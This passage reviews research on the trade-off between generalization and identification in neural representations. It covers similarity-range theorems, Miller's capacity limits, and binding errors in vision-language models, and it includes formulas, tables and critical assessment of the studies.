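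Codes that overlap by 0.95 still differ, and without noise a readout can separate any two codes that overlap by less than 1. *CLIP Behaves like a Bag-of-Words Model Cross-modally but not Uni-modally* (2025) found that linear classifiers could recover details from CLIP's image codes that CLIP did not use when matching images with captions. Some of CLIP's errors therefore come from the comparison between image and text, not from the image code.

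Further training can also make the missing details more prominent. *un²CLIP* (2025) improved CLIP's results on the matching test by fine-tuning it. *Kernel-based Unsupervised Embedding Alignment for Enhanced Visual Representation in Vision-language Models* (2025) brought CLIP's codes closer to DINOv2's and gained two to three percentage points.

These methods still have to fit everything into one code. *Eyes Wide Shut?* also tried giving a language model information from both CLIP and DINOv2. With the two codes added together, giving more weight to DINOv2 improved the model's answers about visual details but made it worse at following instructions. Keeping the codes separate and alternating between them in the model's input improved its answers about details without making it worse at following instructions.

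## Exact limits from a finite similarity range, 2021 to 2026

Wang and Liu found by trial and error that their image networks worked best at an intermediate temperature. Their experiments could not show how much identification a system must lose for a given gain in generalization. Nurisso and colleagues derived an exact answer for a simple case. They first released the paper in June 2025 and published it at the International Conference on Learning Representations in 2026.

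Their theory assumes that a system stops registering differences in similarity beyond a certain distance. They call this distance the system's resolution, but a larger value means a coarser code, so "similarity range" is a clearer name. Noise, rounding errors or a network's activation function could impose such a limit.

### Two tasks and one similarity function

In 2021, *No Coincidence, George*, by Frankland, Webb and colleagues, proposed the similarity and identification tasks that the theory analyzes. The probe is a random stimulus in the similarity task and repeats an earlier stimulus in the identification task. With two stimuli to choose from, guessing scores 0.5 on both tasks.

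The model picks each stimulus with probability proportional to its similarity to the probe, so if the two similarities are 0.6 and 0.2, it picks the more similar stimulus 75% of the time. If both similarities are zero, it picks one at random.

The simplest similarity function with a finite range is a threshold, which equals 1 for two stimuli at most a distance ε apart and 0 otherwise. Let b be the share of all stimuli within ε of a given stimulus. If hues are evenly spread around a circle and ε is 90 degrees, the range covers a quarter of the circle in each direction, so b is 0.5.

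### The scores for two stimuli

If b is the same for every stimulus, the score on the similarity task depends only on how many of the two stimuli lie within range of the probe.

| Stimuli within range | Probability | Chance of a correct choice |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | (1 − b)² | 1/2 |
| One | 2b(1 − b) | 1 |
| Both | b² | 1/2 |

If only one stimulus is within range, it must be the closer one, so the model is always right. In the other two cases both stimuli have the same similarity to the probe, and the model guesses. Multiplying each probability by the chance of a correct choice and adding the results gives the generalization score:

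pS = 1/2 + b − b².

In the identification task, the repeated stimulus always has a similarity of 1 to the probe. The other stimulus causes confusion only if it is also within range, which happens with probability b. The model then guesses, so the identification score is

pI = 1 − b/2.

| Share within range, b | Range on the hue circle | Generalization, pS | Identification, pI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 18° | 0.59 | 0.95 |
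| 0.25 | 45° | 0.69 | 0.88 |
| 0.5 | 90° | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| 0.75 | 135° | 0.69 | 0.63 |
| 0.9 | 162° | 0.59 | 0.55 |

Both stimuli are out of range on 81% of similarity trials at b = 0.1, and both are within range on 81% at b = 0.9. On those trials, the model cannot determine which stimulus is closer, so generalization is equally poor at both values of b. Identification is much worse with the longer range.

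Identification and generalization trade off only from b = 0 to b = 0.5, and this part of the curve is the Pareto front. Beyond b = 0.5, lengthening the range makes both scores worse, and some shorter range always gives the same generalization with better identification.

Further gains in generalization also bring larger losses in identification along the front. When the range is very short, gaining one percentage point of generalization lowers identification by half a point. At b = 0.25, it lowers identification by a full point. Going from b = 0.4 to b = 0.5 raises generalization by only one point, from 0.74 to 0.75, and lowers identification by five. A system that needs both abilities would therefore do better with a shorter range than the one that is best for generalization.

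### Residual similarity and uneven spaces

A real system may assign some similarity to stimuli that are far apart. Nurisso and colleagues represent this by a constant Δ, the similarity of any two stimuli beyond the range. They call it noise, although it does not fluctuate. When only one stimulus is within range of the probe, the model now chooses it with probability 1/(1 + Δ) instead of always. The scores become

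pS = 1/2 + (b − b²)(1 − Δ)/(1 + Δ) and pI = (2 − (1 − Δ)b)/(2 + 2Δ).

With Δ = 0.1, both scores at b = 0.5 fall from 0.75 to 0.70. At b = 0.1, generalization falls from 0.59 to 0.57 and identification from 0.95 to 0.87. Even a system with an extremely short range now identifies stimuli correctly only 91% of the time, because the wrong stimulus is always slightly similar to the probe. The best range for generalization still covers half of the stimuli.

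The number of neighbors within range may also vary from one stimulus to the next. If ⟨b⟩ is the average share within range and Var(b) is its variance, then without residual similarity

pS = 1/2 + ⟨b⟩ − ⟨b⟩² − Var(b),

while identification depends only on the average. Suppose that 80% of stimuli form one tight cluster and the other 20% form another, and that the range spans a cluster but not the gap between them. The average share within range is then 0.68, and the generalization score is 0.66. An even space with the same average would give 0.72. One fixed range cannot suit both clusters, since most probes fall in the large cluster, where both stimuli are often within range.

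Milder unevenness has a much smaller effect. Stimuli near the ends of a line have fewer neighbors than those in the middle, but for evenly spaced stimuli this lowers the best possible generalization score only from 0.750 to 0.741.

### How far the curve is universal

The theorem supports a narrower claim than either version of the paper's abstract makes. If similarity is a threshold function and b is the same for every stimulus, the curve is the same for hues, directions or any other stimuli, but it changes with a different similarity function. The published abstract states that any model with a finite range "must lie on a universal Pareto front", and the first version describes the result as a "fundamental limit".

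Nurisso and colleagues themselves derive the scores for stimuli on a circle when similarity declines in a straight line from 1 at distance zero to 0 at distance ε:

pS = 1/2 + b − (3/2 − ln 2)b² and pI = 1 − (1 − ln 2)b.

The difference comes from trials on which both stimuli are within range. With a threshold function, the model chooses at random on these trials. With a linear decline, the closer stimulus has the higher similarity, and the model chooses correctly with an average probability of ln 2, or 0.69. The best generalization score rises to 0.81, at b = 0.62, where identification is also 0.81. A system with linear decline can therefore exceed the best generalization score on the threshold curve and also be better at identification.

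An exponential decline does even better, by an amount that depends on the smallest similarity the system can register. The next table applies the same calculation to exponentials that drop to zero below a cutoff. Each row gives the scores at the best range for generalization.

| Similarity function on a circle | Share within range, b | Generalization | Identification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
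| Linear decline | 0.62 | 0.81 | 0.81 |
| Exponential, zero below 0.01 | 0.69 | 0.85 | 0.90 |
| Exponential, zero below 0.000001 | 0.84 | 0.92 | 0.96 |

Without a cutoff, the conflict disappears. The probability of choosing the closer stimulus is 1/(1 + exp(−μ(d₂ − d₁))), where d₁ and d₂ are the distances of the closer and farther stimulus from the probe and μ is the steepness of the exponential. Only the difference between the distances matters, so a steeper exponential raises this probability on every trial. If similarity falls by a factor of e every 90 degrees of hue, the scores are 0.65 for generalization and 0.72 for identification. At 18 degrees they are 0.88 and 0.93, and at 1.8 degrees both are about 0.99.

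This last case requires very high precision. Two hues 90 and 100 degrees from the probe would have similarities of about 2 × 10⁻²² and 7 × 10⁻²⁵. Their ratio is about 260 to 1, but a residual similarity of 0.001 would make the two hues indistinguishable. Extra precision also extends the range slowly. For an exponential of a given steepness, lowering the cutoff from one in a hundred to one in a million only triples the range.

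A finite range therefore creates a trade-off under the theory's choice rule, but how severe the trade-off is depends on how finely the system grades similarity within that range. The threshold function is the worst case because it ignores every difference between stimuli within range.

The trade-off also depends on the choice rule. The model picks stimuli in proportion to their similarity. If it always picked the more similar stimulus, a similarity function that declined linearly over the whole circle would give perfect scores on both tasks. The trade-off would return if noise could reverse the order of two nearly equal similarities.

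The curve is exactly independent of the stimulus space only for threshold functions. When Nurisso and colleagues simulated similarity that declines linearly with distance, in spaces with one to eight dimensions, adding dimensions shifted the curve toward better identification, while generalization scores stayed about the same. This is probably because, in a space with many dimensions, most of the stimuli within range lie near its outer edge, where their similarity to the probe is close to zero and they cause little confusion.

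Finally, the theory assumes that a system uses one range for both tasks. If a system with a threshold function could switch ranges between tasks, it would score close to 1 on identification with a very short range and 0.75 on generalization with b = 0.5. Shifts of attention like those in Nosofsky's model might allow similar switching.

### A small network that learns its own range

Nurisso and colleagues tested whether a network would develop a finite range through training. Their network has 50 inputs, one for each stimulus, 10 hidden units and 50 outputs. Each stimulus i produces a hidden code w_i, a list of 10 numbers. The output for stimulus j is

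max(0, w_i · w_j),

the dot product of the two codes, with negative values replaced by zero. This replacement is the work of the rectified linear unit (ReLU), a standard component of neural networks. The outputs serve as the network's similarity function.

Nelson Elhage and colleagues had used this design in 2022 to study superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has dimensions. At most 10 codes can be mutually orthogonal in 10 dimensions, so 50 codes must overlap. If they all have the same length, the root mean square of their overlaps is at least 0.29.

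The researchers trained the network in three ways, ten times each. In one, it only had to reproduce its input, which rewards codes as close to orthogonal as possible. In the other two, it learned the similarity task with stimuli spaced evenly around a circle or along a line. Training started with positive weights, so that all the codes initially overlapped heavily and the network was poor at both tasks.

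Training to reproduce the input steadily improved identification but left generalization at chance. Some overlap remained between unrelated stimuli. The researchers estimated its size, entered it as Δ in their formula, and accurately predicted the identification score at which training stopped. Networks with more hidden units had less leftover overlap and reached higher scores, as predicted.

At first, training on the similarity task with the circle improved both scores. The network gave neighboring stimuli similar codes, while the codes of distant stimuli came to have negative dot products, which the ReLU set to zero. Similarity therefore had a finite range, within which it declined roughly linearly. The scores closely followed the curve for linear decline, but the threshold formula matched only their general shape.

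As training continued, the range shrank, identification kept improving, and generalization began to fall. This decline is surprising because the training loss rewarded only the similarity task. Generalization was lower for stimuli on a line than for stimuli on the circle, as the formula for uneven spaces predicts.

The experiment is good evidence that a network can learn a finite range without being instructed to, but the ReLU makes this easy because it gives a similarity of exactly zero to any two codes with a negative dot product. Attention in transformers, the architecture of most language models, instead applies an exponential to dot products, and an exponential never reaches zero. Nurisso and colleagues argue that their limits also apply to attention, but the experiment does not test that claim.

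### Bird species

For a more realistic test, the researchers fine-tuned ResNet-50, a convolutional network already trained on photographs, on 11,788 pictures of 200 bird species. The identification task was to determine which of two species a bird belonged to. The similarity task was to determine which of two species was more closely related to a third, according to a database of when species diverged.

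The training loss was

L = (1 − α)·L_id + α·L_sim,

where L_id penalized errors in naming species and L_sim penalized differences between distances in the network's code and evolutionary distances. The researchers varied α from 0 to 1. They also imposed a threshold on distances in the code, so that two birds counted as similar only if their codes were closer than the threshold.

Raising α improved generalization and reduced identification. The effect was strongest at intermediate thresholds, where generalization improved by up to 25% compared with α = 0, while identification typically fell by 10% to 20%. At very low or very high thresholds, α could make little difference. Networks with higher α also generalized better to species left out of training.

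In a narrow band around a threshold of 40, moderate values of α improved both scores, so the trade-off was not universal even here. The two-stimulus formulas allow this if the range starts out too long. For example, shortening it from b = 0.8 to b = 0.6 raises generalization from 0.66 to 0.74 and identification from 0.60 to 0.70. Changing α could have a similar effect by moving the codes farther apart at the same threshold.

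The bird experiment demonstrates a trade-off directly, but it supports the formulas less strongly than the small network does. This is because a weighted loss can produce a trade-off whenever its two parts favor different features, regardless of the similarity range. For example, distantly related species may look alike and closely related ones may differ in color, so a network that arranges birds by ancestry may have to give less weight to some of the visual details most useful for naming them.

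### Birth years in language models

The researchers could not set the similarity range of existing language models, so they looked for signs that these models have one. They tested three small models: Gemma 2 (2 billion parameters), Llama 3.2 (3 billion) and Qwen2.5 (7 billion). Each question gave the birth years of two people and asked which was born closer to a third year.

The two birth years lay 20, 50, 100 or 200 years on either side of a central year between 1500 and 1699. The third year ranged from 300 years before the central year to 300 years after it. The researchers used 40 central years and asked each question 20 times with different names.

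All three models did well when the third year was near one of the birth years, and worse as it moved away from both. Nurisso and colleagues estimate a range of about 70 to 80 years. They compare the results with a similarity function that declines exponentially to a constant level:

g(d) = exp(−μd) + Δ.

Suppose the exponential part falls by a factor of e every 25 years and the constant Δ is 0.05. The two are then equal at a distance of 75 years. A model with this similarity function that must choose whether 1550 or 1650 is the birth year closer to 1400 is right only 51% of the time, compared with 98% without the constant.

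Every year before 1550 is 100 years closer to 1550 than to 1650, so a pure exponential predicts the same accuracy for all of them. The models' falling accuracy is therefore evidence against a pure exponential.

Accuracy would also fall if the models compared distances by their ratio, so the fall does not prove that similarity has a finite range. For example, if similarity were inversely proportional to the square of the distance, it would never level off. A model would then be right 97% of the time for a year 20 years before the earlier birth, and 74% of the time for one 150 years before it.

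Independent work also suggests that similarity between years depends on more than the number of years between them. Li, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *The Other Mind*, asked 12 language models to rate the similarity of every pair of years from 1525 to 2524. The models included versions of Llama 3.2 and Qwen2.5 in the same sizes as in the birth-year test. The larger models seemed to treat a year close to the present as a reference point and to compress distances logarithmically on either side of it. In five of them, sensitivity to differences between years peaked between 2010 and 2024.

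If the reference point is 2025 and compression is exactly logarithmic, the 75 years from 1600 to 1675 count as much as the 13 years from 1950 to 1963. A range of 70 to 80 years for the sixteenth and seventeenth centuries would then be much too long for the twentieth. The pattern was weaker in small models, so it may not fully apply to the three models that Nurisso and colleagues tested.

Li and colleagues also found that models partly compare years as strings of digits. By that measure, 1599 and 1600 are farther apart than 1500 and 1600, because three digits change instead of one. The theory assumes that similarity depends only on the distance between stimuli, which is not true of years placed on a single line by calendar time.

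Nurisso and colleagues also gave the same three language models longer lists, with up to 100 people born between 800 and 1599. The models were much more accurate at identifying the person born in a given year than at finding the person born closest to a year not on the list, where no score exceeded 0.7. With short lists, Qwen was better than Gemma at finding the closest person, but its identification score fell faster as the lists grew. A trade-off would produce this pattern, and the researchers suggest that Gemma has the shorter similarity range. However, the two models also differ in size and training, which might explain the results instead.

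### Positions and colors in vision-language models

The spatial test used 1,000 images, each with a black square, triangle, heart and star near its four corners and a red X at a random position. Two vision-language models, Gemma 3 with 12 billion parameters and Qwen2.5-VL with 7 billion, had to name the shape closest to the X. Both were reliable when the X was close to a shape and made more errors when it was far from all four. Gemma's region of high accuracy around each shape was smaller than Qwen's, and Qwen's accuracy declined over a broader zone.

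This is weaker evidence for a finite range than the birth-year test provides. An X far from every corner is usually near the middle of the image, where its distances to several shapes are almost equal. A system with unlimited range but slightly inaccurate measurements would also make most of its errors there.

A test with colors measured the similarity function more directly. The researchers showed the models between 4 and 12 colored squares, each labeled with a letter, and then a single square in another image. The models had to give the letter of the most similar color. The researchers recorded the score each model assigned to every wrong letter before answering, and compared these scores with the difference in hue.

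In both models, the scores fell as the difference in hue grew and then leveled off. Gemma's scores dropped in roughly a single step, close to the threshold function in the theorem. Qwen's declined more gradually, and Qwen did better overall. The calculations for threshold and linear functions predict such an advantage, though again the models differ in many other ways. A step could also appear if a model compared colors by name, because it would treat two shades of green as alike and a green and a blue as different, even if the difference in hue were the same.

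The identification scores fell as the number of squares increased, and Nurisso and colleagues could fit the decline with a version of their theorem for more than two stimuli. But identification scores alone cannot reveal a trade-off, because that requires changing the range within one model and measuring both tasks. They acknowledge in the main text, but not in the abstract, that they demonstrated the trade-off directly only in the small network and the bird network, and that showing it in large language and vision models "is still outstanding".

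A vision-language model may also encode more information than its answers show. Frontera Del Valle (2026), in *What Looks Like a Capability Limit in Vision-Language Models*, asked models where an object was in each of 200 photographs, offering the same nine locations in different formats. Chance was 11%. Qwen3-VL, a newer model with 4 billion parameters, chose correctly 68.5% of the time when the locations were described in English phrases, but 20% of the time when they were given as pixel coordinates.

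Qwen2.5-VL, which Nurisso and colleagues had used in their spatial test, was just as accurate with English phrases. It scored about 59% with pixel coordinates but roughly 5% with coordinates on a scale from 0 to 999. The photographs and possible locations were the same, so these differences came from how the model handled the answer options.

This probably does not explain the errors in the earlier spatial test, which asked for the name of a shape. Letters are also unlikely to have caused many errors in the color test, because Frontera Del Valle found that answering with numbered labels instead of color words lowered Qwen3-VL's score by only about one percentage point. But a range estimated from answers in a single format could still result from how a model reads out its code, in which case a different format would give a different range.

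## Several stimuli at once, from Miller's 1956 limit to vision-language models

In 1956 the psychologist George Miller pointed out that people have similar limits in three very different tasks. They can repeat back about seven random digits. In absolute judgment, where they identify stimuli that vary in one quality such as pitch, they can reliably name only about seven. They can tell how many dots are in a display without counting only if there are about six or fewer.

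Miller tried to explain the resemblance with information theory, in which a choice among 2^k equally likely alternatives carries k bits. In absolute judgment, people convey about 2.5 bits, enough to distinguish five or six stimuli, no matter how many are in the set. Immediate memory has no such fixed limit in bits. A digit carries about 3.3 bits and an English word about 10, so seven digits amount to 23 bits and seven words to about 70. Miller concluded that memory holds a limited number of familiar units, or chunks, however much information each one carries. He suspected the resemblance between the limits was a coincidence.

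In *No Coincidence, George*, Frankland and colleagues disagree, arguing that all three limits come from codes that help people generalize to new stimuli but make it hard to keep several stimuli apart at once. The resemblance among the limits has changed since Miller wrote. Later experiments put the limit at three or four items for both visual memory and counting at a glance, while the limit for absolute judgment is still about 2.5 bits.

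### Codes with reusable parts

Overlap between the codes of similar stimuli helps a system generalize. So does compositionality, which means building the code for each object from reusable parts. With 10 colors, 10 shapes and 100 positions, 120 parts are enough to represent 10,000 objects, including ones the system has never encountered. A system with a conjunctive code, which gives every combination its own unrelated pattern, would have to learn all 10,000 separately.

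A compositional code can fail when two objects appear together. A red square and a blue circle activate the same parts (red, blue, square and circle) as a blue square and a red circle, so the code does not show which features belong to the same object. This is the binding problem, which also arose for two dots coded by row and column. People who see a display only briefly sometimes combine features wrongly, an error called an illusory conjunction. For example, they may report a red circle after seeing a red square and a green circle.

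According to Frankland and colleagues, the tasks that interested Miller present stimuli in new combinations, so people have to rely on codes with shared parts and similarities. But the tasks measure how well people identify particular items, which those codes make difficult, and each additional item is another possible source of confusion.

They illustrate the trade-off with codes of 1,000 bits, where the distance between two codes is the number of bits in which they differ. If 1,000 stimuli lie along a line and their codes preserve that order as evenly as possible, neighbors differ in a single bit, so one random error can turn one stimulus's code into another's. They compare this with the Singleton bound, a theoretical upper limit that would allow unrelated codes to differ in about 991 bits, but 1,000 binary codes cannot come close to that. At any position in the code, at most about half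 the pairs can differ, which happens when half the codes have a 1 and half have a 0. The smallest distance therefore cannot be much more than 500 bits.

Similarity still reduces the smallest distance from about 500 bits to one, but compositionality reduces it far less. If color and shape each take up 500 bits and their values have unrelated codes, two objects of the same color can differ in about 250 bits. The 2021 version of the paper, by Frankland and colleagues, was subtitled *Capacity Limits are the Curse of Compositionality*. Later versions attribute these limits to a broader "curse of generalization" that includes similarity.

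A simulation supports this change of emphasis. Each item had two features with 256 possible values, and the model stored an item's two features together, so the binding problem did not arise. Its task was to identify an item from one of its features. With a very steep similarity function, the model could convey the 8 bits needed to pick one item out of 256. As the function became broader, the information conveyed fell to about 3 bits or less for every set size.

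The result depends on noise, although very little is needed. Frankland and colleagues added no noise in an earlier version of the simulation, but the trade-off still appeared because the computer could not represent very small differences in similarity. When they increased the numerical precision, the trade-off weakened.

### How accuracy falls as stimuli are added

Nurisso and colleagues extended their two-stimulus theorem to any number of stimuli, n. As before, b is the share of all stimuli within the similarity range, and similarity is a threshold function. In the identification task, each stimulus other than the one the probe repeats also lies within range with probability b. If k of them do, the model has to guess among k + 1 candidates that look equally similar, so it is right with probability 1/(k + 1). Averaging over all possible values of k gives

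pI = [1 − (1 − b)^n]/(nb).

The table gives this score for two values of b, along with the generalization score from the corresponding formula for the similarity task.

| Stimuli, n | Guessing | Identification, b = 0.5 | Identification, b = 0.1 | Generalization, b = 0.5 | Generalization, b = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.95 | 0.75 | 0.59 |
| 4 | 0.25 | 0.47 | 0.86 | 0.55 | 0.48 |
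| 8 | 0.13 | 0.25 | 0.71 | 0.29 | 0.52 |
| 16 | 0.06 | 0.13 | 0.51 | 0.13 | 0.54 |

A range of b = 0.5 is best for generalizing between two stimuli, but with 16 stimuli it leaves the model little better than chance on both tasks. With b = 0.1, generalization improves slightly as the set grows from 4 to 16 stimuli, because a larger set is more likely to include one within range of the probe.

When n is large, the identification score is close to 1/(bn). Nurisso and colleagues call this a "sharp 1/n collapse" in the capacity to process several stimuli. But chance accuracy also falls as 1/n, so the model's accuracy remains 1/b times chance. If a large set of stimuli is evenly spread, the model can always narrow the probe down to a fraction b of them, which conveys log₂(1/b) bits, or 1 bit at b = 0.5 and 3.3 bits at b = 0.1.

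The amount of information therefore levels off as the set grows, much as it does in absolute judgment. A limit of 2.5 bits corresponds to a b of about 0.18. But a range fixed in physical units cannot explain the human results. Irwin Pollack, whose experiments Miller discussed, found that people hardly improved when the tones in a set were farther apart in frequency. With a fixed range, each tone would have had fewer neighbors within range, and performance should have improved considerably. To fit Pollack's results, the range would have to widen as the tones were spread farther apart.

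A system that could adjust its range would not be limited to the scores for b = 0.5. With eight stimuli, the best range for generalization is about b = 0.17, where both scores are 0.57. Keeping that range for two stimuli would lower generalization from 0.75 to 0.64 but raise identification to 0.92. The theorem therefore predicts severe limits only for a system that is tuned to generalize between very few stimuli and cannot adjust its range when there are more.

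### A network for all three tasks

Frankland and colleagues also built a neural network to simulate the tasks. It represents positions, colors, tones and numbers with periodic tuning like that of grid cells, so similar values have similar codes. A second stage, a Hopfield network, binds an item's features together so that one feature can retrieve the others by pattern completion. Its connections are reset for each new trial or experimental condition.

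A Hopfield network is more likely to settle into the wrong pattern, or a mixture of several, when it stores more patterns or when those patterns overlap more.

To model immediate memory, Frankland and colleagues simulated a task in which people see several colored squares and, about a second later, say whether the square at a marked location has changed color. The network's accuracy was nearly perfect with up to three or four squares and then fell steeply, as people's does. The color it retrieved also became less precise as the number of squares increased.

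In the absolute judgment task, the network learned to associate tones with ranks. The information it conveyed leveled off at about 2.5 bits, and spreading the tones farther apart helped only slightly, as Pollack had found with people. Adding tones near the ends of the range made the middle tones harder to identify, which also happens in people. In the counting task, the network made almost no errors with up to three objects. With more objects it made more errors and took longer to settle, much as people take longer to respond.

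One network design thus reproduces many details of three tasks, but this does not establish that overlap causes the limit. A Hopfield network can reliably hold only about 0.14 patterns per unit, even if the patterns are unrelated. One of the paper's supplementary simulations used 24 units, enough for about three unrelated patterns, so the number of units could account for much of the limit. Frankland and colleagues defend small networks by arguing that the number of units an efficient code needs grows only logarithmically with the number of values it must distinguish. That may be a good reason to expect few units, but it is an argument from limited resources, which their theory was supposed to make unnecessary.

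The simulations also did not include Miller's best-known example, the recall of seven digits, but the theory does offer an account of chunks. A familiar date or word has its own conjunctive code, which overlaps little with the codes of other familiar items, so several can be active together without much confusion. Forming such codes takes repeated experience. This would explain why someone can learn to recall 100 digits by recoding them into familiar groups, yet still have trouble with unfamiliar material.

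### Limited resources and guessing

Other theories explain the limit on visual memory without referring to overlap. In one kind, memory has a small number of slots, and a person has to guess about any item that isn't in one. In another, all the items share a limited resource, such as a fixed amount of neural activity, so each is remembered less precisely as more are added. If a fixed total precision (the inverse of the variance) is divided equally among the items, the typical error is twice as large for four items as for one.

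Researchers still disagree about whether people ever truly guess. Some models without slots attribute apparent guesses to very noisy memories. Ma, Kim and colleagues (2026) reexamined this argument in *Revisiting evidence against the discrete-capacity account of STM limits* and concluded that the modeling had obscured real guesses. Frankland and colleagues' network produces both a sharp drop in accuracy beyond three or four items and a gradual loss of precision, so neither pattern distinguishes their theory from the others. They see their account as compatible with limited resources, but argue that overlap would restrict capacity even if resources were plentiful.

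A better test would keep the number of items the same and vary how similar they are. Similar items should be much harder to remember together than dissimilar ones if overlap is the main cause, but similarity should matter less if slots are. In *Working Memory Capacity Limits are More Important than Feature Similarity*, Bao, Hardman and colleagues (2025) found that when people had to remember two streams of information, the overall limit mattered more than the similarity of the features. This favors slots but does not rule out an effect of overlap, since items with different features may still have overlapping codes in the brain.

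### Confusions in vision-language models

Vision-language models have far more units than the network that simulated Miller's tasks, so researchers can use them to test whether overlap causes problems when resources are plentiful. In 2024 Declan Campbell and colleagues gave GPT-4V and other models tasks that psychologists use to study the binding problem in people, such as searching for an object among distractors. According to Frankland and colleagues, the models were as limited as people who have to process a display too quickly to examine each object. The models made more errors when there were more objects and when the objects shared more features.

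That study measured only the models' answers. Savietto, Campbell and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Representational Failures in Vision Language Models*, looked for the cause in the codes of three open models: the Qwen2.5-VL and Gemma 3 models from the previous section, and InternVL2.5 with 8 billion parameters. They used 36 objects, one for each combination of six colors and six shapes. To find a model's code for an object, they averaged the model's internal activity over images showing only that object in 81 positions, then subtracted the average over all objects.

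In all three models, objects that shared a color or a shape had more similar codes than objects that shared neither, as in a compositional code. The models also used these codes to produce their answers. When the researchers replaced the code for the color of an object in a photograph with the code for another color, the models reported the new color 85% to 96% of the time.

The researchers then showed the models images with up to about 40 shapes and asked whether a particular object, such as a purple heart, was present. They grouped the images by how much the target's code overlapped with the code of the most similar distractor. The table shows the correlation between overlap and accuracy across these groups.

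| Model | Target present | Target absent |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL | −0.90 | −0.83 |
| InternVL2.5 | −0.90 | −0.88 |
| Gemma 3 | −0.97 | −0.69 |

High overlap made the models miss targets and report targets that weren't there. For example, they might report a purple heart in an image that contained only purple stars and blue hearts.

Correlations between group averages are usually much stronger than those for individual images. More fundamentally, the overlap between two of these codes depended mainly on whether the objects shared a feature, so any theory in which shared features cause confusion would predict the same result. Changing the codes altered the models' answers, but the researchers did not test whether reducing the overlap between two objects' codes led to fewer errors.

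The color task from the previous section can be used to compare overlap with physical similarity as an explanation. Savietto and colleagues measured each model's confidence by how far the score of its chosen answer exceeded the average score of the others. Confidence correlated at 0.78 to 0.84 with how much the codes singled out the chosen color, and at 0.60 to 0.66 with a measure based on differences in hue. The two measures predicted which color the model would choose about equally well, with the codes correctly predicting 70% to 75% of choices and hue 67% to 72%.

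Hues that people call green had especially similar codes, which supports the possibility that the models partly compare colors by name. The overlap between two hues generally fell as the distance between them increased to 90 degrees, but it rose again in places at larger distances. The single constant for residual similarity in the theory of Nurisso and colleagues is therefore only an approximation for these models.

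The search task does not test that theory directly, because its confusions come from objects that share features, and Nurisso and colleagues acknowledge that their model leaves out compositional codes. A vision-language model could distinguish purple from blue perfectly and still lose track of which shape was purple.

Haputhanthri, Campbell and colleagues (2026), in *Binding Visual Features Point by Point*, found one way that overlap may lead to errors. In transformers, attention determines how strongly each part of the input influences the processing of another part. They showed Qwen2.5-VL images with one target and 49 distractors, about a third of which shared the target's color, a third its shape and a third neither. The model gave the most attention to distractors that shared a feature with the target. Its codes for single objects also correlated more strongly with an idealized compositional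 code (0.93) than with a conjunctive one (0.63).

### Labeling objects by position

A system can keep compositional codes and still solve the binding problem if it labels each feature with an index for the object that has it. The index does not depend on the feature itself. In a scene with a red square and a blue circle, red and square share one index, and blue and circle share another. The total activity therefore differs from that of a scene with a blue square and a red circle.

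Assouel, Campbell and Webb (2025), in *Visual symbolic mechanisms*, found that Qwen2-VL, a 7-billion-parameter model, uses an object's position in the image as an index. They had the model complete captions, such as one that described every object in an image except one. Attention components in the middle layers computed the omitted object's position, and components in later layers used that position to retrieve the object's color and shape.

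To test this explanation, Assouel and colleagues swapped the position information of two objects inside the model without changing their features. The model then tended to report the color of the wrong object. The swap was 93% to 99% effective in the layers that retrieved features, and much less effective in earlier layers. They also traced binding errors to failures of this mechanism, and could improve performance by correcting its output.

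An index reduces overlap without removing the similarities that help the model generalize. Suppose the feature codes of two objects overlap by 0.9, and the model adds an index of equal length to each, orthogonal to the features and to the other index. The complete codes then overlap by only 0.45, but a readout that uses only the features still treats the objects as similar. This works only if the indices are distinct. If position codes serve as the indices, those of nearby objects may be too similar to separate the objects well enough.

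### Partly separate directions

In monkeys, the partly aligned codes for the values of left and right offers achieve a similar result with less separation. Suppose the left and right values are v and v′, and activity varies with them along two unit vectors whose dot product is s. A readout trained only on left offers outputs sv′ for a right offer presented alone, so it generalizes to the right to the extent that the vectors are aligned.

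When both offers are present, the same readout gives v + sv′, which mixes the two values. A different readout can cancel the right offer, but it multiplies the noise variance by 1/(1 − s²). At s = 0.5, the first readout adds half of the right offer's value, while the second increases the noise variance by only a third. At s = 0.9, the first adds 90% of that value, and the second increases the noise variance more than fivefold.

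This arrangement does not have to break down when there are more items. Suppose each of n positions has its own direction, and every pair of directions has a dot product of s. The variance of the noise in a readout that isolates one value is then multiplied by

[1/(1 − s)]·[1 − s/(1 + (n − 1)s)].

At s = 0.5, this factor is 1.33 for two items and 1.78 for eight, and it never exceeds 2, however many items there are. Partial overlap alone therefore doesn't limit a system to a few items. But the system needs a separate direction for every position and a readout that uses all of these directions. If it has too few dimensions, or has to form the directions quickly for an unfamiliar display, its limit could be much lower.

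### Handling objects one at a time

People can avoid many illusory conjunctions by attending to objects one at a time. If only the red square is active, there is no blue to confuse with its color. Haputhanthri and colleagues tested whether vision-language models could do the same. They began with Molmo, a model that was trained to "point" at objects by writing their coordinates before it answers. As Molmo wrote each pair of coordinates, its attention moved to the corresponding object, although no one had trained its attention to do so. When the researchers replaced the attention for one object with the attention for another, Molmo became more likely to write the second object's coordinates.

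They then trained two versions of Qwen2.5-VL on images with 50 letters in different colors. One version answered immediately whether a target was present, and the other first listed the position, color and shape of the objects. The training images never had more than one target. Both versions learned this task almost perfectly, but only the version that listed the objects worked well when there were more targets. Extra targets should make the search easier, so the version that answered immediately had probably learned a statistical shortcut.

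In a second experiment, models trained to count up to 10 objects had to count between 11 and 15. The version that pointed generalized well, while the accuracy of the version that answered immediately fell to 0%. Binding may not be the only reason, because the version that answered immediately had never been trained to give an answer above 10, whereas the version that pointed numbered the objects as it listed them and could read the total from its list. The coordinates did matter, since models that wrote numbered descriptions with dots in place of coordinates did worse. With photographs, pointing again helped with larger numbers, but both versions had difficulty even with numbers they had seen in training.

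This method takes longer as the number of objects grows, because the model must point to each one. Attending to one object at a time prevents its features from getting mixed up with those of another, but it does not make two shades easier to distinguish if they lie within the same similarity range. The system needs a more precise code to tell them apart.

All these experiments used open models with 7 to 12 billion parameters, much weaker than the leading models of late 2026. Even perfect scores from a stronger model would not necessarily contradict Frankland and colleagues, whose theory concerns how many distinct representations a system can process in parallel. A model can instead handle the objects one at a time by writing out its reasoning or using tools to crop or enlarge the image. To test the theory, researchers would have to compare the model's answers with and without these extra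 steps, using new combinations of features and increasing numbers of objects. If the model were highly accurate only with the extra steps, that would show a way around the limit. If its immediate answers were just as accurate, and its codes still let it generalize to new combinations, the limit would not be as universal as the theory claims.
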